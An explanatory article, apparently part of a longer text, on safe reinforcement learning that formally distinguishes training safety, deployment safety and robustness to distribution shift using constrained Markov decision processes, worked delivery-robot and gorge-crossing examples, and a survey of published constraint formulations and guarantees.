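# Training safety, deployment safety and robustness to distribution shift: three formal requirements for safe reinforcement learning

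## Reinforcement learning with costs: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may cause, which is measured as a cost. Researchers use "safe" for at least three such limits. Training safety means that the agent's cost stays within bounds while it is still learning. Deployment safety means that the trained agent rarely exceeds its limit in use. Robustness to distribution shift means that the agent stays within its limit when its surroundings differ from those in training. An agent can meet any one of these requirements while failing the other two.

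In reinforcement learning, a robot delivering parcels observes the *state* of its environment at each time step: its position, its battery charge, and the people and vehicles nearby. It then takes an *action*, such as turning left at a junction or slowing down, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*. The robot's *policy*, π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. One trip from the depot to a customer's door is an *episode*. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) recommends the approach for tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

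Suppose the robot earns 12 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every five minutes on the road. This reward encourages speed but does not account for harm to pedestrians. The designer therefore adds a *cost*, a non-negative number that the environment returns at each step, separate from the reward, to measure harm or resource use. Here the cost is 1 for every second the robot spends within half a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. In an example from Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, the cost for an electric car could be the energy it uses before it reaches a charger. The delivery robot can take three routes to the customer.

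| Route | Time | Average reward per trip | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market square | 10 minutes | 10 | 6 |
| High street | 25 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| Canal path | 40 minutes | 4 | 1 |

The robot starts without this table and learns the numbers by driving the routes, including the crowded one. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid all harm without some outside knowledge.

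### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c, and a *budget* d, the largest cumulative cost per episode that the designer accepts. For a policy π, write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode and C(π) for the expected total cost:

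R(π) = E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] and C(π) = E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sums run over the steps of one episode, and the expectation E averages over chance events in the street and over any random choices in the policy itself. The agent's task is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A system may have several costs, each with a budget of its own.

With a budget of d = 3, always taking the market square would exceed the budget, and always taking the high street would leave some of it unused. The best policy chooses at random on each trip, taking the high street with probability 3/4 and the market square with probability 1/4, for an expected cost of exactly 3 and an expected reward of 7.75. Optimal policies in CMDPs sometimes have to randomise like this to use the budget exactly. If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and there are few states, linear programming finds the optimum directly.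 The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and reward and cost are both linear in those frequencies. A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, which makes the problem harder.

Two features of this definition matter when setting a budget. The first is discounting. Many texts multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a close pass 200 seconds into the trip counts about 13% as much as one at the depot gate, so a budget on the discounted sum no longer limits the harm of a whole trip. The second is that the constraint applies to the expected cost. If nineteen trips along the high street have zero cost and the twentieth has a cost of 40, the average is 2, so the constraint does not distinguish that street from one where every trip has a cost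 of 2.

Subtracting points for close passes may not keep the robot within its cost budget. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reason: an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere, or if the designer has scaled the penalty badly. The robot's route depends heavily on the size of the penalty. At half a point per unit of cost, the market square still scores best (10 − 3 = 7, against 6 for the high street), and the robot incurs twice the cost its budget allows. At four points per unit, it takes the canal path and gives up most of its reward. The designer knows what cost is acceptable but has no good way of guessing the penalty that would produce it.

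### The Lagrange multiplier

A widely used family of algorithms finds the penalty automatically. The agent maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. Since λd does not depend on the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. After each round of training episodes, the algorithm measures the cost and resets λ to λ + η(C(π) − d), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a step size. The penalty therefore rises while the cost exceeds the budget, which discourages costly actions, and falls when the cost is below the budget. Under suitable conditions, the process converges to the solution of the CMDP. Until then it permits violations, because λ usually starts too low and rises only after the measured cost exceeds the budget.

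In the robot example, suppose that λ starts at 0, that η = 0.1 and, generously, that the robot always finds the best route for the current λ. It spends the first three rounds in the market square at twice the budget, while λ rises to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. At 0.9 the high street becomes the best route. Its cost is below the budget, so λ falls to 0.8 and then 0.7, where the market square is best again. The robot then repeats a cycle of one round in the market square and three in the high street indefinitely. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 3, which is the budget. A developer who plotted only that average would see a system meeting its budget and would miss that one round in four ran a policy at twice the budget.

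Real training runs behave similarly, with more noise. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to this oscillation and overshoot. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so they added terms that respond to the present violation and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised challenge, even for algorithms with a single multiplier.

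Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used a controller from engineering that estimates and cancels disturbances, and reported up to 74% fewer violations on standard benchmarks. Policies early in training are usually far from safe, and forcing the cost down at once produces sharp spikes, so the algorithm starts with a target at the current cost and gradually tightens it towards d. It therefore deliberately allows a controlled excess over d early in training. This is a sensible way to reach a good final policy, but it doesn't help someone who needs every policy during training to stay within budget. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, had already objected that penalty methods in general guarantee the constraint only at convergence, and that a robot can do damage before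 then.

### Learning, release and changing conditions

How much an early violation matters depends on where it happens and what it harms. García and Fernández listed three things that can be harmed during learning: the agent, the learning system and "external entities". For the delivery robot, these are the machine, the developer's test equipment and passers-by. Training in a simulator puts none of them at risk, but Held and colleagues pointed out that simulators and isolated test sites differ from the place of use. A fenced-off site, for example, usually has no people in it, even if the robot will work among people. A robot that must relearn part of its task on arrival may be dangerous while it adapts. Held and colleagues therefore started their robot arm at low torque, and their algorithm raised the limit only as far as the measured rate of unsafe behaviour allowed.

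Developers have two common ways to reduce harm at this stage. A *baseline policy* is one they know to be safe before learning starts, though its reward is usually mediocre. "Always take the canal path" would qualify. Its expected cost of 1 leaves a *margin* of m = 2 below the budget, and the robot can use that margin to experiment. A *safety filter*, also called a shield, checks each proposed action before the agent takes it and rejects or modifies the unsafe ones. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a simple version, a robot helicopter whose hard-coded routine takes over from the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. They thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them in advance, but doubted that it would extend to an agent running a power grid.

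After release, the harm falls on pedestrians and customers, who had no say in the design, instead of staying on the developer's premises. The operator pays for some of it through claims and repairs. The number of trips now matters as much as the average cost per trip. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day and exceeds its budget on one trip in a hundred does so about ten times a day. Deployment safety therefore limits the probability that a single trip goes over budget to at most δ. Training and deployment can also overlap. If the fleet keeps learning after release, it experiments in the street and exposes the public to the risks of training too.

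Then conditions change as the market moves to another square, snow narrows the pavements and the company opens in a second city. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same sequence for a self-driving car, which should not crash while exploring in training, should respect its constraints in deployment, and should cope with new cities, weather and seasons. This last phase may put people at risk whom neither the training nor the tests before release took into account. The failure may also go unnoticed. Amodei and colleagues warned that a machine learning system outside its training conditions can perform badly and still report high confidence, as when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones wrongly.

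*Domain randomisation* is a common precaution. The developer trains the policy across many simulators whose physical parameters, such as wheel grip, parcel weight or crowd density, take random values. A policy heavily optimised in a single simulator tends to exploit its simplifications, as García and Fernández noted. Random variation makes that harder, but it prepares the robot only for the kinds of change the developer thought to include.

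### Origins of the distinction

García and Fernández's 2015 survey already contained the ingredients of all three requirements, though not under separate names. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and the "and/or" left the choice of stage open. They sorted the literature by technique into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first family included both the CMDP and a worst-case criterion over a set of possible environments, a precursor of today's robustness requirement. They observed that most work in this family aimed at a safe final policy and gave little attention to safe exploration during learning.

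A year later Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift as two of five separate problems. They illustrated both with a fictional cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and methods it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Neither problem was new. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which announced the paper, acknowledged that researchers had already given most of the five a good deal of thought. The list did not include deployment safety as a separate problem, but the paper describes keeping the probability of very bad performance small as one technique for safe exploration.

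Researchers still define safe reinforcement learning in different ways. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of "safe" in the literature, including consistent performance across conditions, and adopted a definition broad enough to include robustness. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish safety from robustness because, in their view, robust methods deal with uncertainty about the environment and safe methods deal with explicit constraints. Their definition requires the constraints to hold during training "and" deployment, where the 2015 survey used "and/or". Bista draws the most distinctions, with separate entries for expected-cost, training-time, deployment and robust safety, and advises designers to decide which kind they need before they choose an algorithm.

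## Stating the three requirements precisely

In a constrained Markov decision process, the constraint C(π) ≤ d limits the average cost of one policy in one environment. Training safety extends the limit to many policies, deployment safety replaces the average with a probability, and robustness to distribution shift extends the limit to many environments.

The agent learns over K episodes and runs policy πₖ in episode k. After learning, the developer releases a final policy, π̂. An environment u is one particular set of transition probabilities, such as the streets in dry weather. C(π, u) is the expected total cost of an episode in which policy π runs in environment u, and u is omitted when there is only one environment. Costs in this section are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

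### The three formulas

Training safety is the condition

C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k = 1, …, K.

Training safety constrains a sequence of policies in a single environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines safety during learning this way. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses the term "episode-wise" safety and constrains policies rather than single actions.

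Every policy in the sequence has to meet the cost budget, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one. The delivery robot that cycled between the market square and the high street fails this condition, even though its average cost met the budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) sets a looser standard for reward. It measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy, and tolerates a poor start as long as every episode is safe. The safety condition also covers the first episode, when the agent has no data of its own. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe in an environment they know nothing about.

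Training safety involves randomness at two levels. Within an episode, the robot's starting point and the movements of pedestrians vary, and C averages over them. Across learning runs, the policies vary too, because πₖ depends on what happened in earlier episodes, so restarting the same algorithm on the same streets would produce a different sequence of policies. A guarantee of training safety therefore carries a statistical error α, meaning that all K policies satisfy the condition with probability at least 1 − α over the whole learning run. If α is 0.05, up to one learning run in twenty may contain an unsafe policy. Vignola and colleagues distinguish the two levels and stress that their constraint does not hold every single episode to a cost of d. α therefore does not limit how often individual episodes exceed d.

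Deployment safety is the condition

P( Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d ) ≤ δ when the final policy π̂ runs.

Deployment safety constrains one policy in one environment. Learning has ended, so the only randomness left is the variation between episodes. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study this constraint for discounted costs. Unlike an expected cost, the violation probability is not a sum of contributions from individual steps. Whether one more close pass exceeds the budget depends on how many the robot has already made on that trip. Lu and Yi therefore let the policy depend on the remaining budget, so two robots at the same junction may act differently if one has used more of its budget.

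An average gives no such control, as the earlier example of nineteen trips with cost 0 and one with cost 40 showed. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) raised the same objection to expected-cost constraints in general.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found the same pattern in trained agents. They ran five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25 and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the policy within the constraint at each update, had a mean cost below the budget, at 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139.

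Robustness to distribution shift is the condition

max { C(π̂, u) : u ∈ U } ≤ d,

where U is the uncertainty set, the set of environments in which the constraint must hold. It constrains one unchanged policy across many environments. C still averages over chance events within each environment, but no probability applies to the environments themselves. If one member of U is a flood, the policy must stay within budget during floods, however rare they are. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, use this definition and note that it reduces to an ordinary CMDP when U has one member. A later erratum withdrew their main result, an algorithm for finding near-optimal policies, but the definition is unaffected.

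Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, reverse the sign of the constraint, so that a benefit must stay above a threshold in the worst environment. Both groups also optimise worst-case performance, which the robustness condition does not require. For example, a company may prefer the best reward in ordinary weather, subject to a cost limit in all weather. The environment with the lowest reward may also differ from the one with the highest cost.

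The set of possible environments, U, is different from uncertainty about a single environment. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues tests each candidate policy on many simulated versions of the robot's dynamics. These versions are guesses about one fixed environment, and the algorithm narrows them as data arrive, so testing on them does not check robustness across U. U does not shrink as data arrive, because a robot that has made 10,000 trips in dry weather may still meet a flood.

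### Four routes across a gorge

Suppose the delivery company opens a depot on one side of a gorge, with customers on the other. The robot can take a bridge, a tunnel, a ledge along the cliff or a long detour by road. An accident costs 10 and a trip without one costs 0. The budget is d = 1 and the violation limit is δ = 0.01. Any accident exceeds the budget, so a route's violation probability equals its accident probability. The robot learns in its nominal environment, dry weather, and U contains two environments, dry and flooded.

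| Route | Accident chance, dry | Accident chance, flooded | Expected cost, dry | Expected cost, flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tunnel | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Ledge | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Three learners each fail exactly one requirement. The first tries the ledge in its first episode, has an accident, and takes the detour from then on. The second takes the bridge on every trip, during learning and after release. The third always takes the tunnel.

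| Learner | Training safety (C ≤ 1 in every learning episode) | Deployment safety (violation probability ≤ 0.01) | Robustness (C ≤ 1, dry and flooded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge once, then detour | Fails: 10 | Meets: 0 | Meets: 0 |
| Always bridge | Meets: 0.5 | Fails: 0.05 | Meets: 0.5 |
| Always tunnel | Meets: 0.05 | Meets: 0.005 | Fails: 1.5 |

The learner that tried the ledge ends with the safest policy available, and no test of that policy would reveal the accident. The bridge passes every check on average cost in both dry and rainy weather, yet one trip in twenty ends in an accident. The tunnel looks excellent in dry weather but not in rain. A developer who tested it for a whole dry summer would record about one accident in 200 trips, which is half the permitted rate.

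The number d has two meanings in these formulas. In the training and robustness formulas, it limits an average, and a limit of 1 permits an accident on one trip in ten. In the deployment formula, it separates acceptable episodes from unacceptable ones, and δ limits how often the unacceptable ones occur. A designer who changes the formula but keeps the same value of d may change the level of protection without noticing.

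### Phase, statistic and environments

Each of the three requirements specifies a phase, a set of environments, a statistic of the episode's cost, and a limit. The requirement is met if, for every policy in that phase and every environment in that set, the statistic is at most the limit.

| Requirement | Phase | Statistic | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training safety | Every policy run during learning | Average | Nominal only |
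| Deployment safety | Final policy | Probability of exceeding d | Nominal only |
| Robustness | Final policy | Average | Every member of U |

A designer can fill in each blank independently. There are two phases (during and after learning), three statistics (the average, the probability of exceeding d and the worst realised value) and two options for the environments (the nominal one or all of U), which gives twelve combinations. The table lists three of them. "Safe" doesn't refer to a particular combination until the designer has specified all three choices.

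Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a combination that is not in the table. They require every policy during training to keep the robot inside a set of safe states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. To make this probability tractable, they treat it as the average of a variable that equals 1 if the episode stays safe and 0 otherwise. They note that a suitably chosen expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent. If the gorge company adopted their combination, with an accident as the unsafe state, the bridge would fail the requirement during training as well as in deployment.

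Their theorem also uses both δ and α. δ is the violation limit in the constraint on each policy. α is the error in the guarantee that the constraint holds throughout training, and it grows in proportion to the number of policy updates. At an error of 0.0001 per update, 1,000 updates give an α of 0.1. The guarantee also allows a small excess over δ, made up of the bias in the algorithm's estimates and the sampling error. Tightening the constraint in advance by the same amount removes this excess.

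The strictest probabilistic combination applies the limit δ to every policy from the first episode onwards and in every environment in U. In the gorge example, only a robot that takes the detour from the start meets this requirement.

The constraint can also use statistics other than the three above. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) gives a single general constraint that accepts an expectation, the probability of reaching a bad state, a variance or a conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a specified worst fraction of episodes. CVaR depends on the size of an excess, while the violation probability depends only on how often one occurs. For the dry tunnel, half of the worst 1% of trips have an accident, so their average cost is 5. The tunnel therefore exceeds a CVaR budget of 1, although its violation probability is within the limit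 of 0.01.

Zhang and Weng also separated safe learning from safe execution. In their comparison of the algorithms of the time, Lagrange-multiplier methods could handle variance or CVaR but gave no guarantee during learning. CPO and two related methods were designed for safety during learning but handled only constraints on expected cost. They built their own algorithm to fill that gap.

There are intermediate options for the environments too. Xu and colleagues distinguish robust formulations, which assume nothing about how likely each environment is, from distributionally robust ones, which use partial knowledge of the probabilities. A designer can also average over environments, as domain randomisation does during training. At the gorge, if floods affect a fraction p of trips, the tunnel's expected cost is 0.05 + 1.45p, which stays within budget until p exceeds about 65%. Averaging over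 the weather can therefore make the tunnel acceptable even though it exceeds its budget whenever it floods.

The same calculation affects deployment safety. If a fraction p of trips meet a flood, the tunnel's violation probability is 0.005 + 0.145p, which exceeds the 0.01 limit once p is above about 3.4%. A developer who counts floods this frequent as part of the nominal environment will reject the tunnel on deployment safety alone, while one who defines the nominal environment as dry weather will find the fault only by checking robustness.

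### Realised cost during learning

The training formula limits an expected cost, which nobody ever observes in a single episode. A trip over the bridge costs 0 or 10, never 0.5. Vignola and colleagues accordingly estimate expected cost in their experiments by averaging over separate evaluation runs at each stage of learning. People who work near a learning robot may care more about what actually happens, and for them a stricter version is available:

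Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d in every learning episode k = 1, …, K.

This changes the statistic from the average to the worst realised value. The version of Mestres and colleagues lies between the two and limits the violation probability of every policy. The table gives the verdicts during learning in dry weather. In the table, "certainty" means that a violation has probability zero.

| Learner | Expected cost of every policy ≤ 1 | Violation probability of every policy ≤ 0.01 | No episode over budget, with certainty |
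|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge once, then detour | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always bridge | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Always tunnel | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Always detour | Meets | Meets | Meets |

With the certainty version, the bridge fails both training and deployment safety, and the tunnel fails both training safety and robustness. Only the learner that tried the ledge still fails exactly one requirement.

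If certainty is too much to demand, the designer can instead limit the chance of any violation during the whole of learning. That chance depends on the number of episodes, K. Over 100 episodes, the robot has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding an accident on the bridge (0.95 to the power of 100) and about a 61% chance in the tunnel. If the designer wants at least a 95% chance of an accident-free learning run, the tunnel is acceptable for up to ten episodes and the bridge for only one. The expected-cost version doesn't depend on K, so a robot could cross the bridge a million times, have about 50,000 accidents, and satisfy the requirement throughout.

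The distinction disappears if nothing is random. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes a deterministic environment, in which a deterministic policy produces one trajectory from each starting state, so the average equals the realised value. The only uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of how the environment works. The paper requires every state the agent visits to be safe, during and after learning, with no time limit, so developers cannot comply by halting the experiment just before a violation. A robot travelling at full speed one metre from the edge of the gorge has not yet violated the requirement, but it may already be unable to avoid going over.

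### Seven formulations in the literature

Papers on safe reinforcement learning rarely state their constraints in the form used here. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the common constraints into seven formulations. The table omits their discount factors and writes cₜ for the cost at step t and dₜ for the limit on that cost, which may vary over time.

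| No. | Formulation | Constraint | Statistic | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | Average | Episode |
| 2 | Expected time in unsafe states | E[number of steps in unsafe states] ≤ d | Average | Episode |
| 3 | Joint chance constraint | P(any unsafe state during the episode) ≤ δ | Probability | Episode |
| 4 | Expected cost per step, varying limit | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Average | Step |
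| 5 | Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(Σ cₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Worst realised value | Episode |
| 6 | Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ b) = 1 for every t, with b constant | Worst realised value | Step |
| 7 | Almost-sure cost per step, varying limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | Worst realised value | Step |

"Almost sure" means with probability 1. Formulation 1 is the ordinary CMDP constraint, and many well-known algorithms are based on it. Formulation 2 suits a robot that must avoid certain places, for example at a disaster site. Formulation 7 suits a car on a road where the speed limit changes.

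The seven formulations differ in their statistic and in whether they limit a whole episode or each step. Each constrains a policy without specifying whether the policy runs during training or deployment. Wachi and colleagues record this separately, marking whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. Their list for formulation 1 alone includes algorithms with each of these marks. They observe that methods with guarantees during training typically use almost-sure limits on each step, while methods that aim for safety only after convergence usually use cumulative costs. The formulas do not require this pattern.

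Wachi and colleagues class offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data, as inherently safe during training because the agent does not act in the environment while it learns. No policy πₖ runs, so none can violate the training condition. Several of the offline algorithms they list have no safety guarantee after convergence, so they meet the training requirement trivially but may not meet the deployment requirement. Whoever recorded the data may also have acted unsafely while collecting it.

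All seven formulations assume a single transition function, so none expresses robustness. Adding "for every u ∈ U" to any of them produces a robust version.

The deployment formula is also missing from the list, but formulations 3 and 5 are special cases of it. It becomes formulation 5 when δ is zero, and formulation 3 when the budget is zero and every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. Allowing a small but non-zero chance of exceeding a positive budget therefore requires a formulation outside the seven, such as the chance-constrained problem of Lu and Yi.

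Wachi and colleagues also prove that some formulations can replace others. Formulation 2 is formulation 1 with a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. It can also serve as a cautious substitute for formulation 3, because the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Other conversions use the remaining budget, which is d minus the costs so far. An episode stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget, so formulation 5 becomes formulation 7 with the remaining budget as the varying limit. For example, a robot with a budget of 3 that has already spent two seconds too close to people has one second left. A similar argument turns formulation 1 into formulation 4.

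Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice, and therefore see formulations 4 and 7 as promising. However, converting formulation 1 to formulation 4 sets each limit to the expected remaining budget under the policy in question, so the limits change with the policy and a designer cannot write them down in advance.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea while the agent is running. A policy that meets its episode budget in expectation can still take isolated unsafe actions, so the method also checks each action. It derives a threshold for each step from the remaining budget, the time left and the context, then adjusts the policy's proposed action to satisfy that threshold.

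### Questions to settle before choosing a method

Wachi and colleagues say the choice of statistic and phase depends on the application, but warn that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward. Whoever writes the specification can choose both by answering the following questions.

- Where does learning take place, and whom can it harm? If the robot learns entirely in a simulator, the training condition may be unnecessary until it arrives on site. If it learns among people, the condition applies from the first episode.
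- Does the agent keep learning after release? If so, there is no single final policy, and the deployment and robustness conditions have to cover every later version.
- What is one episode? A limit of δ = 0.01 per trip gives a robot that makes 20 trips a day about an 18% chance of at least one violation each day, if the trips are independent. If the company cares about days, it should define the episode as a day or choose a smaller δ.
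- Does the size of an excess matter? An accident costing 10 and one costing 10,000 count equally towards a violation probability. If the difference matters, the specification also needs a limit on the average or on CVaR.
- Is any episode over budget acceptable? If not, the statistic is the worst realised value, and the specifier should check that some policy can meet it. Vignola and colleagues model disturbances as Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound, and under that assumption an absolute limit on a robot's position is usually impossible to guarantee.
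- Which conditions vary by chance within the nominal environment, and which belong in U? For the tunnel, the answer for floods decides which requirement it fails.
- How large may α be, and what does it cover? An error of 5% for one learning run becomes much larger for a company that trains a separate robot in each of 50 cities and wants all of them to be safe.
- Does anyone already know a policy that meets the whole combination? At the gorge the detour does. Without such a policy, the specifier cannot tell whether the requirement is achievable, and an agent that must be safe from its first episode has nothing to run.

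## Bounding cost while the agent learns

Training safety requires every policy the agent runs during learning to stay within the budget. Many published guarantees about violations during learning are weaker, because they limit only a total over all episodes. Suppose a robot with a budget of d = 1 has costs of 2, 0 and 1 in its first three episodes. Researchers summarise such a record in three ways.

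| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of excesses | (2 − 1) + (0 − 1) + (1 − 1) | 0 |
| Sum of positive excesses | (2 − 1) + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Maximum cost | largest of 2, 0 and 1 | 2 |

Training safety limits the maximum. In the signed sum, the unused budget of the second episode cancels the excess of the first, so the violation doesn't show. A robot with a cost of exactly 1 in every episode would have the same signed sum. For the delivery robot that cycled between the market square and the high street, the signed sum returns to zero after every cycle of four rounds, while the sum of positive excesses grows by 3 per cycle and reaches 3,000 after 1,000 cycles.

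### Which measure each result bounds

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) bounds the signed sum, which it calls "cost regret". This is the total cost up to time T minus T times the budget per step, and the paper proves that its expected value grows no faster than about T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound allows a total excess of 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The main example is a wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping its average queue of waiting data packets short. The signed sum suits this problem because a short queue at night makes up for a long one in the afternoon. It would not suit a limit on collisions, because days without accidents do not make up for an accident.

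Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limited the mean cost of each step and bounded the sum of the positive excesses over that limit, so a step below the limit cannot offset one above it. In the worst case, their bound grows in proportion to √K over K episodes. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the bound grows far more slowly, as a power of log K. The agent does not need a safe policy to start with, but it does violate the limit while it learns, and the bound does not distinguish many small excesses from a few large ones.

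A good average is also little guide to the policy the developer will release, because Lagrange-multiplier methods can oscillate around the budget, as the delivery robot did. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds terms that damp the oscillation and proves a guarantee for the last policy. For problems with few states, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimum falls from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is from 100 trillion episodes to a million. The guarantee covers only the last policy, so earlier ones can still exceed the budget.

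The results that come closest to training safety limit the expected cost in every episode, but a single outcome can still be very bad. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) stress this in *Safety by Design*, which studies bandit problems, where no decision affects later ones. In drug dosing, for example, a larger dose may make side effects less predictable as well as worse on average. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps the probability that the realised cost exceeds the limit at or below δ in every round.

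| Result | Quantity it limits | Limit | Safe policy known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Signed sum of excesses | Grows like T^(2/3) | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | Sum of positive excesses, per step | Grows like √K | No |
| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost of every episode | d | Yes, with some margin |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Expected discounted cost of every episode | d | Yes |
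| Mestres and colleagues | Constraint value after every policy update | Slightly above the limit | Yes, as the starting policy |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | Violation probability in every round | δ | No, but a dose of zero is safe |

### Why the first episode needs prior knowledge

The first two rows of the table need no safe policy because they tolerate violations. The others cannot start without one, as a simple example shows. Suppose a robot must choose between two tunnels that look the same. In environment A, the left tunnel costs 0 and the right tunnel costs 10. In environment B, the costs are swapped. If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected cost is 10(1 − p) in A and 10p in B. For any p, at least one of these is 5 or more. With a budget of 1, therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode in both environments, and returning the robot to the start afterwards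 does not undo the cost.

The algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano doesn't need to be given a safe dose, but it still relies on prior knowledge. It assumes that a dose of zero has zero cost, that effects scale with a known dose-response curve, and that known constants limit both the patient's sensitivity and the noise. These assumptions yield a safe first dose before any patient has been treated. For example, with a limit of 1, a noise scale of 1, a maximum mean toxicity of 2 at full dose and δ = 0.01, the first dose may have up to 1/(√(2 ln 100) + 2), or about 20%, of the full effect. The guarantee fails if the true sensitivity is higher than the assumed maximum.

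Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. The usual assumption is ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and studied agents that are "asymptotically optimal" in every computable environment. The expected future reward of such an agent eventually approaches the best available from its current position, in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could in principle calculate.

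They proved that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They chose that word because a real-world agent that has lost every means of destroying itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

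The proof depends on how much such an agent has to explore. In some computable environment, an action that was bad the last thousand times leads to high reward the next time. An agent that must eventually do well in all computable environments therefore has to keep trying every course of action, infinitely often. If one course of action has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance that the agent has been destroyed is 63% after 1,000 attempts and above 99.99% after 10,000.

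The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that even without this assumption, the conclusion holds for every asymptotically optimal agent designed up to that time. They also note that the definition of optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal.

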